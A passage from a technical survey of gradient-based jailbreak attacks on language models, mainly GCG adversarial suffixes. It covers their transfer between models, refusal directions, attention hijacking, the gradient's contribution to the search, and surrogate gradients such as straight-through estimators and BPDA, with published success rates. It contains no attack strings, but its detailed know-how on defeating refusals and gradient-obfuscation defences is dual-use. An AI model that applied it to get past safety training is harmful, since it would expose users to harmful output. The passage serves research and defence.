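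The position of the tokens also matters. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five models with 100 AdvBench requests, placing the optimised tokens either before or after the request. When they attacked the same model they had optimised on, tokens before the request did better on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%), and tokens after it did better on Mistral 7B (94% against 71%). On the other three models, the two positions differed by at most eight points.

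They then tried the tokens on the other models, first in their original position and then at the opposite end of the request. The table shows the results for tokens optimised as suffixes, where a success in either position counts.

| Optimised on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
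| Mistral 7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Whether a suffix transfers depends mainly on the target model. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, and at most 5% worked on Qwen2.5, although searching directly on each model succeeded for over 40% of requests. Vicuna, the main source model in the 2023 experiments, was vulnerable to suffixes from every source model.

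Much of the apparent transfer to Vicuna comes from the second attempt. In the position they were optimised for, suffixes from the other four models succeeded on 15% to 25% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that Vicuna answered 24% of their AdvBench requests with no suffix, though they used a different judge and a smaller sample. Tokens optimised as prefixes on those four models succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests when placed in front. The similarity of these rates across the four models suggests that Vicuna may be sensitive to strange text in general before a request, and that the optimisation may contribute little.

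### Model size and newer models

The newest models in that table date from 2024, so it doesn't show how far suffixes transfer to models released in 2025 and 2026. Direct attacks on newer models offer some indirect evidence. Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests as judged by GPT-4o, far below their rates on the models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. On harmful coding requests, they succeeded 12.3% of the time.

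Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, arguing that a larger model's loss is harder to optimise. Their comparison can't establish this, because the three models come from three developers and differ in much besides size. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each search also tested only 20,000 candidate suffixes, less than a tenth of the number in the original GCG experiments.

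*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison within a single family, Gemma 3, using a faster variant of GCG that searches over mixtures of tokens. The success rate fell from 57.7% on the 1-billion-parameter model to 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. It reached 100% on a 270-million-parameter model, but the suffix made that model's output incoherent. Successes were counted with a list of refusal phrases, which usually overstates them, so the zero is more trustworthy than the higher figures. According to the paper, Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but all the models in the family share that vocabulary, so it can't explain why success falls with size.

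The comparison does not show whether the 12-billion-parameter model would resist a longer search. Cakar and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and chose not to run longer attacks on larger models because of safety concerns and limited computing power.

Older results on Llama 2 show an effect of model size only for universal suffixes. In the HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues list, universal suffixes succeeded less often as the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, with rates of 20.0%, 8.7% and 5.5%. Separate suffixes for each request succeeded at similar rates on all three models: 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0%.

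Reliable transfer from small open models to models of 2025 and 2026 is unproven, and the low success rates of direct attacks on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 12B are a reason to doubt it. Those rates don't rule it out, because a direct attack is not always the strongest one. In HarmBench's tests on Llama 2 70B, suffixes optimised on several models together succeeded on 15.2% of requests, nearly three times the rate for universal suffixes optimised on the 70B model itself.

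### Refusal as a direction

If a model refuses every harmful request by the same internal route, a suffix that blocks the route will work on many requests. Arditi and colleagues found evidence of such a route in a model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

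r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They did this for each layer and for each of the template tokens, the fixed tokens that the system inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. They then kept the one difference vector that had the strongest effect on refusals. To erase this direction from an activation x, they scaled r to a length of 1, which gives r̂, and removed the part of x that points along it:

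x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the part of x along r̂ has length 3. Removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at a right angle to r̂.

When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token in 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

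These interventions show that one direction strongly affects whether a model refuses. The evidence linking that direction to suffixes is weaker. In an analysis they call preliminary, Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found that it kept the direction from spreading to later tokens. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that over 60% of the internal features behind refusals overlapped between different sets of harmful requests, which gives some support to the idea that different requests lead to refusal by a shared route. GCG was ineffective on both models in that study, so the suffixes had to be taken from elsewhere.

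In Llama 2, the system prompt can evidently produce refusals without the direction. When Arditi and colleagues altered the 7B model's weights so that it could no longer represent the direction, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. They suspect that model families differ in how they respond to system prompts, and the prompt's wording alone did not seem to account for the effect.

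Cakar and colleagues searched for a suffix that suppresses the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B, but two classifiers found few harmful answers. Such a search should work well if suffixes work by suppressing that direction. The researchers replaced GCG's usual loss with the size of the activations' component along the direction, averaged over all layers and tokens, and tested the resulting suffix on new requests. By their list of refusal phrases, 91% of the answers were successes, but so were 39% of the answers without a suffix. The classifiers, which checked for harmful content, flagged only 9% and 1% of the answers with the suffix. When the researchers erased the direction from the activations instead, the classifiers flagged 54% and 62%.

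The suffix removed the stock refusal phrases, but the model still didn't help. The search ran for only 200 steps, and ordinary GCG scored 0% with both classifiers under the same limit, so a longer search might do better. Cakar and colleagues also found that targeting all layers and tokens removed more refusal phrases than targeting one layer and one token. They think this suggests that the model's representation of refusal is spread out, but add that the broader target may instead give the search a more informative gradient.

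A refusal direction helps explain why one suffix can affect many requests. It doesn't explain how a string of odd tokens suppresses that direction, or why the same string would do this in another model, where the direction is a different vector in a different space.

### Attention just before the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how a suffix takes effect. In each layer, a step called attention lets the vector for one token take in information from earlier tokens, and this is the only way a suffix can influence later tokens. Working mostly with Gemma 2 2B, they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from different parts of the text that followed it. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the template tokens just before the answer, but blocking it from the opening of the answer stopped attacks only occasionally.

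The suffix contributes something beyond the compliant opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether its only role at the template tokens was to produce that opening. They wrote the opening into the answer themselves and blocked the same path again, and most attacks still failed.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. For 300 requests, they paired a suffix that had worked with one that had failed, and copied the output of the attention step at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the failed attack then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix.

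Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token, as shares that add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the share of other added text, including hand-written attacks. In the example they show, the contribution of the harmful request nearly disappears in the later layers. They call this hijacking. Across 350 suffixes, those with a larger share at layer 20 tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The relationship remained when they included only cases where the model had refused, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks.

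This would explain universality. The template tokens are the same after every request, so a suffix that dominates them has a similar effect across requests. It also fits with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues measured at the template tokens. If little information about the request reaches those tokens, the model is less likely to represent the request as harmful.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether attention causes universality, or only correlates with it, by increasing attention and then reducing it. They first changed the loss to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix, while still searching on a single request. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They then weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from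 the user's text to the template tokens. On a set of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to between 9% and 24% on the three models, and scores on two tests of general ability dropped by at most 2.2 points. They had collected these suffixes before weakening the links, so the result doesn't show how well the altered models would resist a new search.

Hijacking accounts for only part of the difference between suffixes, since a rank correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variation in rank. The measure also captures only the size of a suffix's contribution at the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions in the activations the suffix strengthens.

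Attacks that put the tokens before the request are harder to explain this way. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention in successful attacks on Llama 2 7B. When the tokens came after the request, they drew more attention in the later layers, as in the experiments on Gemma. When the tokens came first, attention at most layers stayed on the request. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target phrase and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it at the template tokens. But a prefix can evidently succeed without drawing attention away from the request as a suffix does.

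Hijacking also doesn't explain why transfer between models is lopsided. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 were among the most successful on other models, while suffixes from other models had no effect on Llama 2. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared suffixes within one model at a time, and a suffix that dominates the template tokens in one model may not do so in another.

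## How much the gradient contributes to the search

GCG runs the model on each candidate swap before choosing one, so the gradient affects only which swaps GCG tests. If the gradient contained no information, the shortlist would be random, but GCG would still test 512 candidates per step and make the best swap among them. The gradient's contribution is therefore the difference in results between testing shortlisted tokens and testing random ones.

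In an invented example, 1% of the shortlisted swaps lower the loss by a useful amount, compared with 0.25% of all possible swaps. Testing 512 swaps per step would find at least one useful swap 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵¹²) with the shortlist and 72% of the time with random tokens. A random search would need about 2,050 tests per step to match the shortlist, or about four times as many. Published experiments give only indirect evidence of how much the gradient reduces the number of tests in practice, and the reduction may differ a great deal between models.

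### Why a slope is a poor guide to a swap

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the error in GCG's linear estimate with a Taylor expansion. The true change in loss equals the estimate plus a remainder that depends on the distance between the old and new embeddings. The remainder is negligible when that distance is very small, but the embedding table fixes the distance between any two tokens, so the search cannot shrink it to make the estimate more accurate.

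The analysis by Xu and colleagues shows how fast the error can grow. They assume a limit M on how sharply the slope of the loss changes, which gives

true change ≤ −|∇L| d cos θ + ½ M d²,

where |∇L| is the length of the gradient, d is the distance between the embeddings, and θ is the angle between the jump and the direction of steepest descent. The first term is GCG's estimate, and the second is the most by which the true change can exceed it. For a token twice as far away in the same direction, the estimate doubles and the possible error quadruples. The formula guarantees a lower loss only if d is less than 2|∇L| cos θ / M. In a model with dozens of layers, M may be so large that few tokens, or none, are that close.

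Training gives no particular reason to expect a smooth path from one token to another, because the model processes only the embeddings of actual tokens and what it learns need not hold between them.

Tokens also interact. Suppose the loss is 1.0. Changing the third token of the suffix would raise it to 1.2, and changing the seventh would raise it to 1.1, but changing both would lower it to 0.4. The gradient treats each position as if the others stayed fixed, so it can't identify the pair. GCG's exact tests can't find the pair either, because they try one swap at a time, so a more accurate gradient would not remove this limit. Because tokens interact, each swap also changes the slopes at all the other positions, which is why GCG computes a new gradient at every step.

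### How well estimates match true changes

Li and colleagues compared two rankings of shortlisted tokens, one by the gradient and one by the true change in loss. Their measure of agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.044 over 640 samples. It rose to 0.285 when they added a penalty for tokens far from the current one, which supports the explanation that long jumps cause much of the gradient's error.

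The value of 0.044 is low, but it covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist. The gradient could still be good at separating those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. GCG draws its candidates from the shortlist with equal probability, so it doesn't use the order within the shortlist. The gradient's usefulness therefore depends on whether shortlisted tokens are better than the rest of the vocabulary.

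In their work on activating features inside Gemma 2 2B, Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, kept those that improved the result, and looked up how the gradient had ranked them. More of these tokens had good ranks than poor ones, so the gradient's estimate carries information about the vocabulary as a whole.

They also looked at candidates from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens. Improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, much as the result of Li and colleagues suggests, but the largest improvements were concentrated among the best-ranked tokens. This matters because GCG makes only the best swap in each batch, so a few exceptional candidates help it more than many slightly good ones.

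Gradient ranking also missed many useful tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled candidates from the model's own predictions for a position, many of the tokens that helped had middling or very poor gradient ranks. Those with the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The experiment covers only 50 features in one small model, and some features respond to just a single word, so the search problem differs from changing a refusal into an answer.

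### The same search with and without the gradient

The most direct test is to run GCG twice and replace the shortlist with random tokens in one of the runs. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) did this in a study of defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The defences in the study fine-tune a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the data.

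Pandya and colleagues compared guided and unguided searches on 50 examples, each with an instruction and some accompanying text. At the end of the text they added an instruction to print a particular word, followed by a 20-token suffix to optimise. The loss measured how unlikely the model was to output that word. Both searches ran for 500 steps. At each step, they computed the exact loss for 512 candidate swaps and made the swap with the lowest loss. The guided search drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradients at each position, and the unguided search used 256 random tokens at each position. Each pair of runs started from the same random suffix.

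They repeated this up to five times per example with new starting suffixes, and subtracted the unguided search's lowest loss from the guided search's. A negative difference means that the gradient helped. When they averaged over the fewest runs, the mean difference across the 50 examples was 0.7 (standard deviation 8.4). When they averaged over the most, it was −0.2 (standard deviation 2.5). The average loss curves of the two searches stayed very close throughout.

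A difference of 8.4 in the loss corresponds to a factor of more than 4,000 in the probability of the target, so luck in a single run could outweigh any effect of the gradient. Running each search once on a few examples could have made guidance look very helpful or harmful. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the loss is too irregular for its local slopes to predict much about distant tokens.

The experiment rules out a large average benefit, but not a moderate one. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. If the true difference were −0.9, guidance would typically make the target two and a half times as likely. That could matter to an attacker when the target is already nearly the model's most likely output, but not when its probability is one in a million.

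It is also unclear how far the result applies to jailbreaks of ordinary chatbots. The description of the experiment does not name the model, but the setting is that of two defences meant to make injected instructions ineffective. If neither search makes much progress against such a model, the two will perform about equally, however much the gradient helps on other models. The target was also a single short word unrelated to refusals. Meade and colleagues found that GCG succeeds within a few steps on some models and stalls on others. A model on which it makes quick progress would be a better test of whether the gradient helps.

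The 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, in which GCG beat the other methods, included no search without a gradient, so it does not show how much the gradient contributes. AutoPrompt used the same gradient as GCG, and the two methods that rely most on gradients, PEZ and GBDA, did worst. If anything, those results suggest that the exact test contributed more than the gradient.

### Getting more out of the gradient

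If ranking tokens more carefully by the gradient improves the search, that is evidence that the gradient contains usable information. Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack is one such improvement. GCG's estimated reduction, |∇L| d cos θ, grows with distance as well as alignment, so a distant token can outrank a better-aligned one, as token A did in the earlier example. TAO-Attack avoids this by shortlisting tokens on cos θ alone.

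When Xu and colleagues changed only the ranking, the success rate rose from 55% to 65% and the average number of steps fell from 687 to 620. In runs where both versions succeeded, the new ranking also made the loss fall faster and vary less. The success rates in this part of the study are all multiples of 5%, so the test may have used 20 requests, in which case the improvement is two requests. Changing the loss to penalise refusals and dropping a template that had the model describe its own answer as harmful made a much larger difference, together bringing the success rate to 100% in an average of 261 steps.

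The 55% comes from one of their controls, a version of GCG that kept the original ranking but tested tokens with better scores more often. Plain GCG, which does not use the scores once it has the shortlist, also reached 55%. We would expect this if the order within the shortlist is close to random, as Li and colleagues measured.

Li and colleagues' method corrects the ranking by adding the distance penalty to the estimates. It then draws more candidates from the top of the corrected ranking and records tested suffixes so that it never tests one twice. Repeats had accounted for about 6% of GCG's tests. With 32,000 tests per request, an eighth of GCG's usual number, the method's success rate averaged 78.1% on five open models and was 88.7% on the newest of them, Qwen3.5 4B.

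Avoiding repeats can explain only a small part of that saving, so most of it presumably comes from choosing better candidates. But the distance penalty doesn't use the gradient. Nearby tokens may be good candidates simply because a small change is less likely to undo the suffix's progress, and testing random nearby tokens might give some of the same benefit. The saving is also measured against GCG's standard budget of 256,000 tests, which may be more than GCG needs on easier models.

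GCG doesn't use the gradient to choose which positions to change, but *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) does. It multiplies each suffix token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts the masks by gradient descent during the search. An added penalty pushes the masks towards 0, so a mask stays high only if its token helps lower the loss. The search then changes tokens with high masks more often and deletes those with very low masks, restoring a token if its removal raises the loss. Because a mask can change by tiny amounts, its gradient doesn't have to predict the effect of a large change.

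On 50 AdvBench requests and three models, the method used the masks to remove only 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes (about one token) and 7.5% from 30-token ones (about two). The largest cut reduced a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. Punctuation and function words tended to have lower masks than words with more meaning. Mu and colleagues present this as evidence of redundancy, but it shows at least as clearly that most tokens in a suffix matter. Because so many tokens matter, interactions between them are likely to be common.

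Judged by a list of refusal phrases, the average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones. The average attack took about 17% less time, but the reduction varied widely between models. With 20-token suffixes, the time fell by 29% on Llama 2 7B but by only 8% on the 13B version. These reductions are modest, and Mu and colleagues did not test how much of them comes from shorter suffixes and how much from concentrating on the tokens that matter.

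### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

GCG can also work with an approximate gradient. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the activations at an intermediate layer. The model already computes those activations when it processes the input, so the attack no longer needs a backward pass. The rest of GCG stays the same, including the exact test.

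The predictor's training data came from running ordinary GCG on 80 HarmBench requests and recording the activations and the true gradient at each step. Adding variants of each suffix with one token changed at random brought the total to 16,640 examples. The predictor works only for the model and the kind of request it was trained on. Because training it requires real gradients, it can save computation only for someone who already has the weights.

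The table gives success rates on 320 other HarmBench requests and on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark. The random suffixes in the first column were chosen without any search.

| Model and benchmark | Random suffix | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
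| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did at least as well as the exact gradient in every row, and all the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. On Qwen3 4B, the most recent of the three models, both versions mostly failed, with success rates of 5.0% and 4.4% on HarmBench and 0% on JailbreakBench. Each search ran for only 25 steps, so the results don't show whether the exact gradient would do better in a longer run.

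Ciosek and colleagues report that the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast without the backward pass. The original GCG settings use one backward pass for every 512 forward passes, so one would expect a smaller speedup, and the result probably depends on the setup they tested.

Ciosek and colleagues also attacked the same models by changing the embeddings directly, and the results show how much the exact test protects the search. This kind of attack follows the gradient through continuous space, as an attack on an image does, without testing alternatives and discarding the bad ones. With ten gradient steps per attack, replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one cut the success rate on HarmBench from 72.1% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5 3B, from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama 2 7B and from 35.6% to 3.9% on Qwen3 4B. The researchers think the errors accumulate from step to step.

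For one attack of this kind on Qwen2.5 3B, the cosine between predicted and exact gradients was about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions give a value close to 0. No figure was reported for the predictor used with GCG. If it was similar, GCG tolerates a gradient that points well away from the true one.

This tolerance has two possible explanations. A rough gradient may be enough to put some good tokens on the shortlist, and the exact test then picks them out. Or the shortlist may matter so little that any set of tokens would do, in which case predicted and exact gradients would perform equally well because both contribute almost nothing. Distinguishing the two would require running GCG with random candidates on the same requests, which Ciosek and colleagues did not do. Their results with random suffixes show only that some kind of search is necessary.

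### Searches that never compute a gradient

Attackers had succeeded without gradients before any of these comparisons. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used a random search that changes a few suffix tokens at a time and keeps each change that makes the first token of the target phrase more likely. The search needs only the probability of that token, which some commercial services returned along with their answers. The paper reported a 100% success rate on many models of the time, as judged by GPT-4.

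That attack combined random search with a hand-written prompt template, and for some models the search started from a suffix that had already worked on another request. The result therefore shows that an attacker could succeed without the gradient, but not that random search is as efficient as GCG from the same starting point. The unguided search of Pandya and colleagues is similar, but it tries many more candidates per step and uses no special template, and it allows a fairer comparison.

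BEAST, another method from 2024, builds its text from left to right. It keeps a set of partial texts, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and retains the ones with the lowest loss. Cardoso and colleagues adapted it to their task and compared it with GCG on 486 features. GCG produced the stronger activation for 56.4% of them. It did better on features in the early layers, while BEAST did slightly better on those in the last layers.

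The two methods also tended to fail on different features, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then divides its swaps equally between gradient shortlists and the model's own predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features. Gradient shortlists evidently include some tokens that the other methods miss, but they are one of several sources of candidates.

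### What a faulty gradient costs the attacker

If a model contains a step with no useful gradient, the backward pass returns slopes that are partly or wholly wrong, and fewer good tokens reach the shortlist. The forward pass runs the step as usual, so the exact test still gives the true loss for every candidate, and the search still makes the best swap it has tested.

The search therefore slows down by an amount that depends on how much the gradient was helping. In the example with shares of 1% and 0.25%, a fault that lowers the share of good swaps on the shortlist from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of tests the search needs, and a fault that makes the shortlist no better than random quadruples it. A misleading gradient could make the shortlist worse than random, but an attacker can avoid this by testing random tokens instead, so the search slows down by at most the factor by which the intact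 gradient had sped it up.

On the models that Pandya and colleagues tested, that factor appears to be close to one, so removing the gradient would make little difference. The factor may be several times larger on a model where GCG makes quick progress, but an attacker with the weights could still make up for the missing gradient by running more tests.

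## Steps with no useful gradient, and what can stand in for one

An attacker can make up for a missing gradient by testing more candidates or by computing a surrogate gradient, which is the gradient of a smooth or substitute function that behaves roughly like the real step. Because GCG tests candidates exactly, the surrogate only has to produce a better shortlist than random choice would, but methods without an exact test need a more accurate surrogate.

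### Three ways a gradient can fail

The simplest failure is a slope of zero, which f(x) = round(x) has everywhere except at its jumps. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a single zero makes the gradient zero for everything that comes before the rounding.

At a jump, the slope doesn't exist. The function

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

has no derivative at x = 0. A computed number rarely lands exactly on a jump, but text can't change by small amounts at all, so a tokenizer has no slope with respect to the characters it reads.

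A gradient can also exist, be exactly right, and still mislead. Take

f(x) = x² if x < 1, and x − 10 otherwise.

At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, so a search for a lower value will reduce x until it reaches x = 0, where the value is 0. Increasing x to 1 would have lowered the value to −9. The slope describes only the branch in use, not the other one. This failure is harder to notice than a zero slope because the search keeps moving and the loss keeps falling.

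### Where models make hard choices

GCG searches over tokens, but the user of a chat service sends text. If the search puts the tokens "hot" and "el" side by side, the text reads "hotel", and if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokenizer will give the model that one token instead. The search has then computed the loss for an input the model never receives. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a standard version of GCG deals with this. It converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens have changed, unless every candidate fails the check. The check needs no gradient, but it can remove some of the best candidates, and the exception means that mismatches can still occur.

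Images can pass through a similar step. Many models that accept images use an adapter to convert them into vectors by smooth operations, so an attacker can adjust the pixels by gradient. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studies Chameleon, an open-weight model from Meta that instead turns images into tokens. An encoder computes 1,024 vectors from the image, and a quantiser replaces each one with the closest entry in a fixed table, the codebook. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change which entry is closest, so the slope is zero, as with rounding.

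Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they normally sample each token according to its probability. An attacker can fix one sampled piece of reasoning and compute the gradient of the loss for an answer that follows it. That gradient is correct for the fixed reasoning, but it can be misleading because it leaves out how a new suffix would change the reasoning.

One way around this is to make the reasoning text the target. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this to make models reason for longer and so use more computing power, rather than to jailbreak them. The attack uses GCG to make long, pre-generated reasoning texts more likely, concentrating on the tokens whose probability depends most on the prompt. Further terms in the loss reward words that tend to open a new line of thought and penalise the tokens that end the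 reasoning.

On 50 maths problems, the suffixes increased the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 574 to 1,914 tokens when the model always chose the most likely token, and from 476 to 1,437 when it sampled. Random suffixes left the length at about 500 in both cases. The method works without a gradient through the sampling, presumably because many different texts count as long. A refusal may depend on a few particular points in the reasoning, and a fixed text would be a poorer guide to those.

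Some services also route between whole models, using a router that estimates how hard a query is and sends it to a cheap model or an expensive one. In an example from *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a router scores the cheap model at 0.64 and the expensive one at 0.36 for a question about the capital of France. A suffix that changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.45 does not change the choice, so the slope of the decision is zero until the order reverses. An attacker who can read the scores can follow their gradient instead, but commercial routers typically reveal only which model they picked. Top-k routing makes the same kind of choice between experts inside a mixture-of-experts model.

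### The real step forwards, a substitute backwards

The straight-through estimator runs the real step in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. If g is the step and f is everything after it, the estimate is

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), computed at z = g(x).

Let g(x) = round(x) and f(z) = (z − 3)², and start at x = 1.4. Then g(x) is 1, the loss is 4, and the true slope is 0. The estimator gives 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, which correctly indicates that x should rise. If each step subtracts a tenth of the estimate from x, x goes through 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 to 2.6, which rounds to 3, where the loss is zero.

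The estimate is good only if g(x) stays close to x. With g(x) = 4 − round(x), the output falls as x rises, so the estimated gradient has the wrong sign and moves x away from the solution. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes defences that break this condition on purpose.

An attacker who knows the function can choose a better substitute than the identity. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They developed it to test image classifiers whose defences included steps that an attacker could not differentiate. BPDA picks a smooth function h with h(x) ≈ g(x) and uses its slope in the backward pass:

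∇f(g(x)) ≈ h′(x) × ∇f(z), computed at z = g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also found that the real function has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the substitute in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. They add that BPDA can help even if the network is already differentiable, by giving a more useful gradient than the true one. In the example with two branches, a smooth blend of x² and x − 10 would have a slope that reflects the lower values beyond x = 1.

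Rando and colleagues built such a substitute, called a tokenizer shortcut, for Chameleon's quantiser. The shortcut is a small two-layer network that processes each of the encoder's 1,024 vectors. One version outputs an embedding directly. The other outputs a probability for every token, and the model then uses the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. They trained both versions on public images to imitate the real quantiser, then adjusted an image's pixels by gradient descent to make the model likely to begin its reply by complying. The table gives the success rates on 80 requests from JailbreakBench, with a separate image for each request.

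| Output of the shortcut | Tested with the shortcut | Tested with the real quantiser |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Token probabilities | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Only the last column describes the model as other people would run it. GCG succeeded on 63.8% of the same requests with a text prompt, so the paper's claim that images outperform text holds only while the shortcut is in place. But by the paper's estimate, a successful image took less than 40% of the computation needed for a successful GCG prompt, because each image step needs one forward and one backward pass instead of hundreds of tests.

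The two versions differ in error because an unconstrained embedding can lie far from every real token, and the quantiser then replaces it with something quite different. A mixture of token embeddings stays closer to real tokens, especially if one token has most of the weight.

The network that outputs probabilities imitated the quantiser so closely that it put nearly all the probability on one token. The gradient for every other token almost vanished, which made it as useless as the real quantiser's. At that setting, only 12.9% of attacks succeeded with the shortcut and none with the real quantiser. Flattening the probabilities raised the success rates to those in the table, but flattening them further lowered both again, because a substitute that is too smooth leads to images that the real quantiser doesn't preserve.

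### Mixing tokens instead of choosing one

A continuous relaxation applies the same idea to the suffix itself. Each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, the search adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and the attacker converts the mixture into real tokens at the end. One widely used version is the Gumbel-softmax. It keeps a score φ for every token at each position and computes the weights w and the mixed embedding e as

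w = softmax((φ + n) / τ),  e = Σᵥ wᵥ Eᵥ,

where Eᵥ is the embedding of token v, n is random noise from a distribution called Gumbel, and τ is a temperature. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. With this noise, the token that has the highest noisy score is a random draw from the probabilities that the scores φ define.

The temperature τ sets how far the mixture is from a single token. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 and no noise, the weights at τ = 2 are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At τ = 0.1, the first token has a weight of 0.99995, so the mixture is almost a real token. But the slope of that token's weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w)/τ, which falls from 0.125 at τ = 2 to less than 0.0005 at τ = 0.1. If the noise brings the top two scores level, the slope at τ = 0.1 is 2.5. A low temperature therefore makes the gradient nearly zero most of the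 time and very large occasionally, so the gradient from a single sample is a poor estimate of the average.

GBDA, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts such scores and then draws real texts from the resulting distribution. PEZ, from 2023, works with vectors and has no noise. As Cakar and colleagues describe it, PEZ moves each vector to the nearest token embedding before computing the loss, and then applies the gradient from that point to the original vector. This is the straight-through estimator with "find the nearest token" as the real step:

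z ← z − η ∇L(nearest(z)),

where η is the step size.

In the earlier example with four tokens, the search starts from the original token at (0, 0) and can reach A at (2, 0), B at (1, −1) and C at (0.5, −0.5). B has the lowest loss. With a step size of 0.8, the vector z moves to (0.8, −0.4), where C is nearest, and then to (1.28, −0.48), where B is nearest. The slope at B is not zero, so the next step moves z to a point where A is nearest, and the one after that brings it back to B. The search finds the best token, but the attacker needs a record of past losses to know which one it was.

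Both methods did far worse than GCG in the 2023 comparison, and Cakar and colleagues also found that PEZ underperformed for jailbreaks.

### What goes wrong when a mixture becomes tokens

A relaxed search can reach a very low loss on mixtures of tokens and still produce a useless suffix. Suppose two tokens have embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is z², where z is the embedding of the mixture. An equal mixture lies at 0 and has a loss of 0. Rounding it to either token raises the loss to 1, the highest value any mixture can have.

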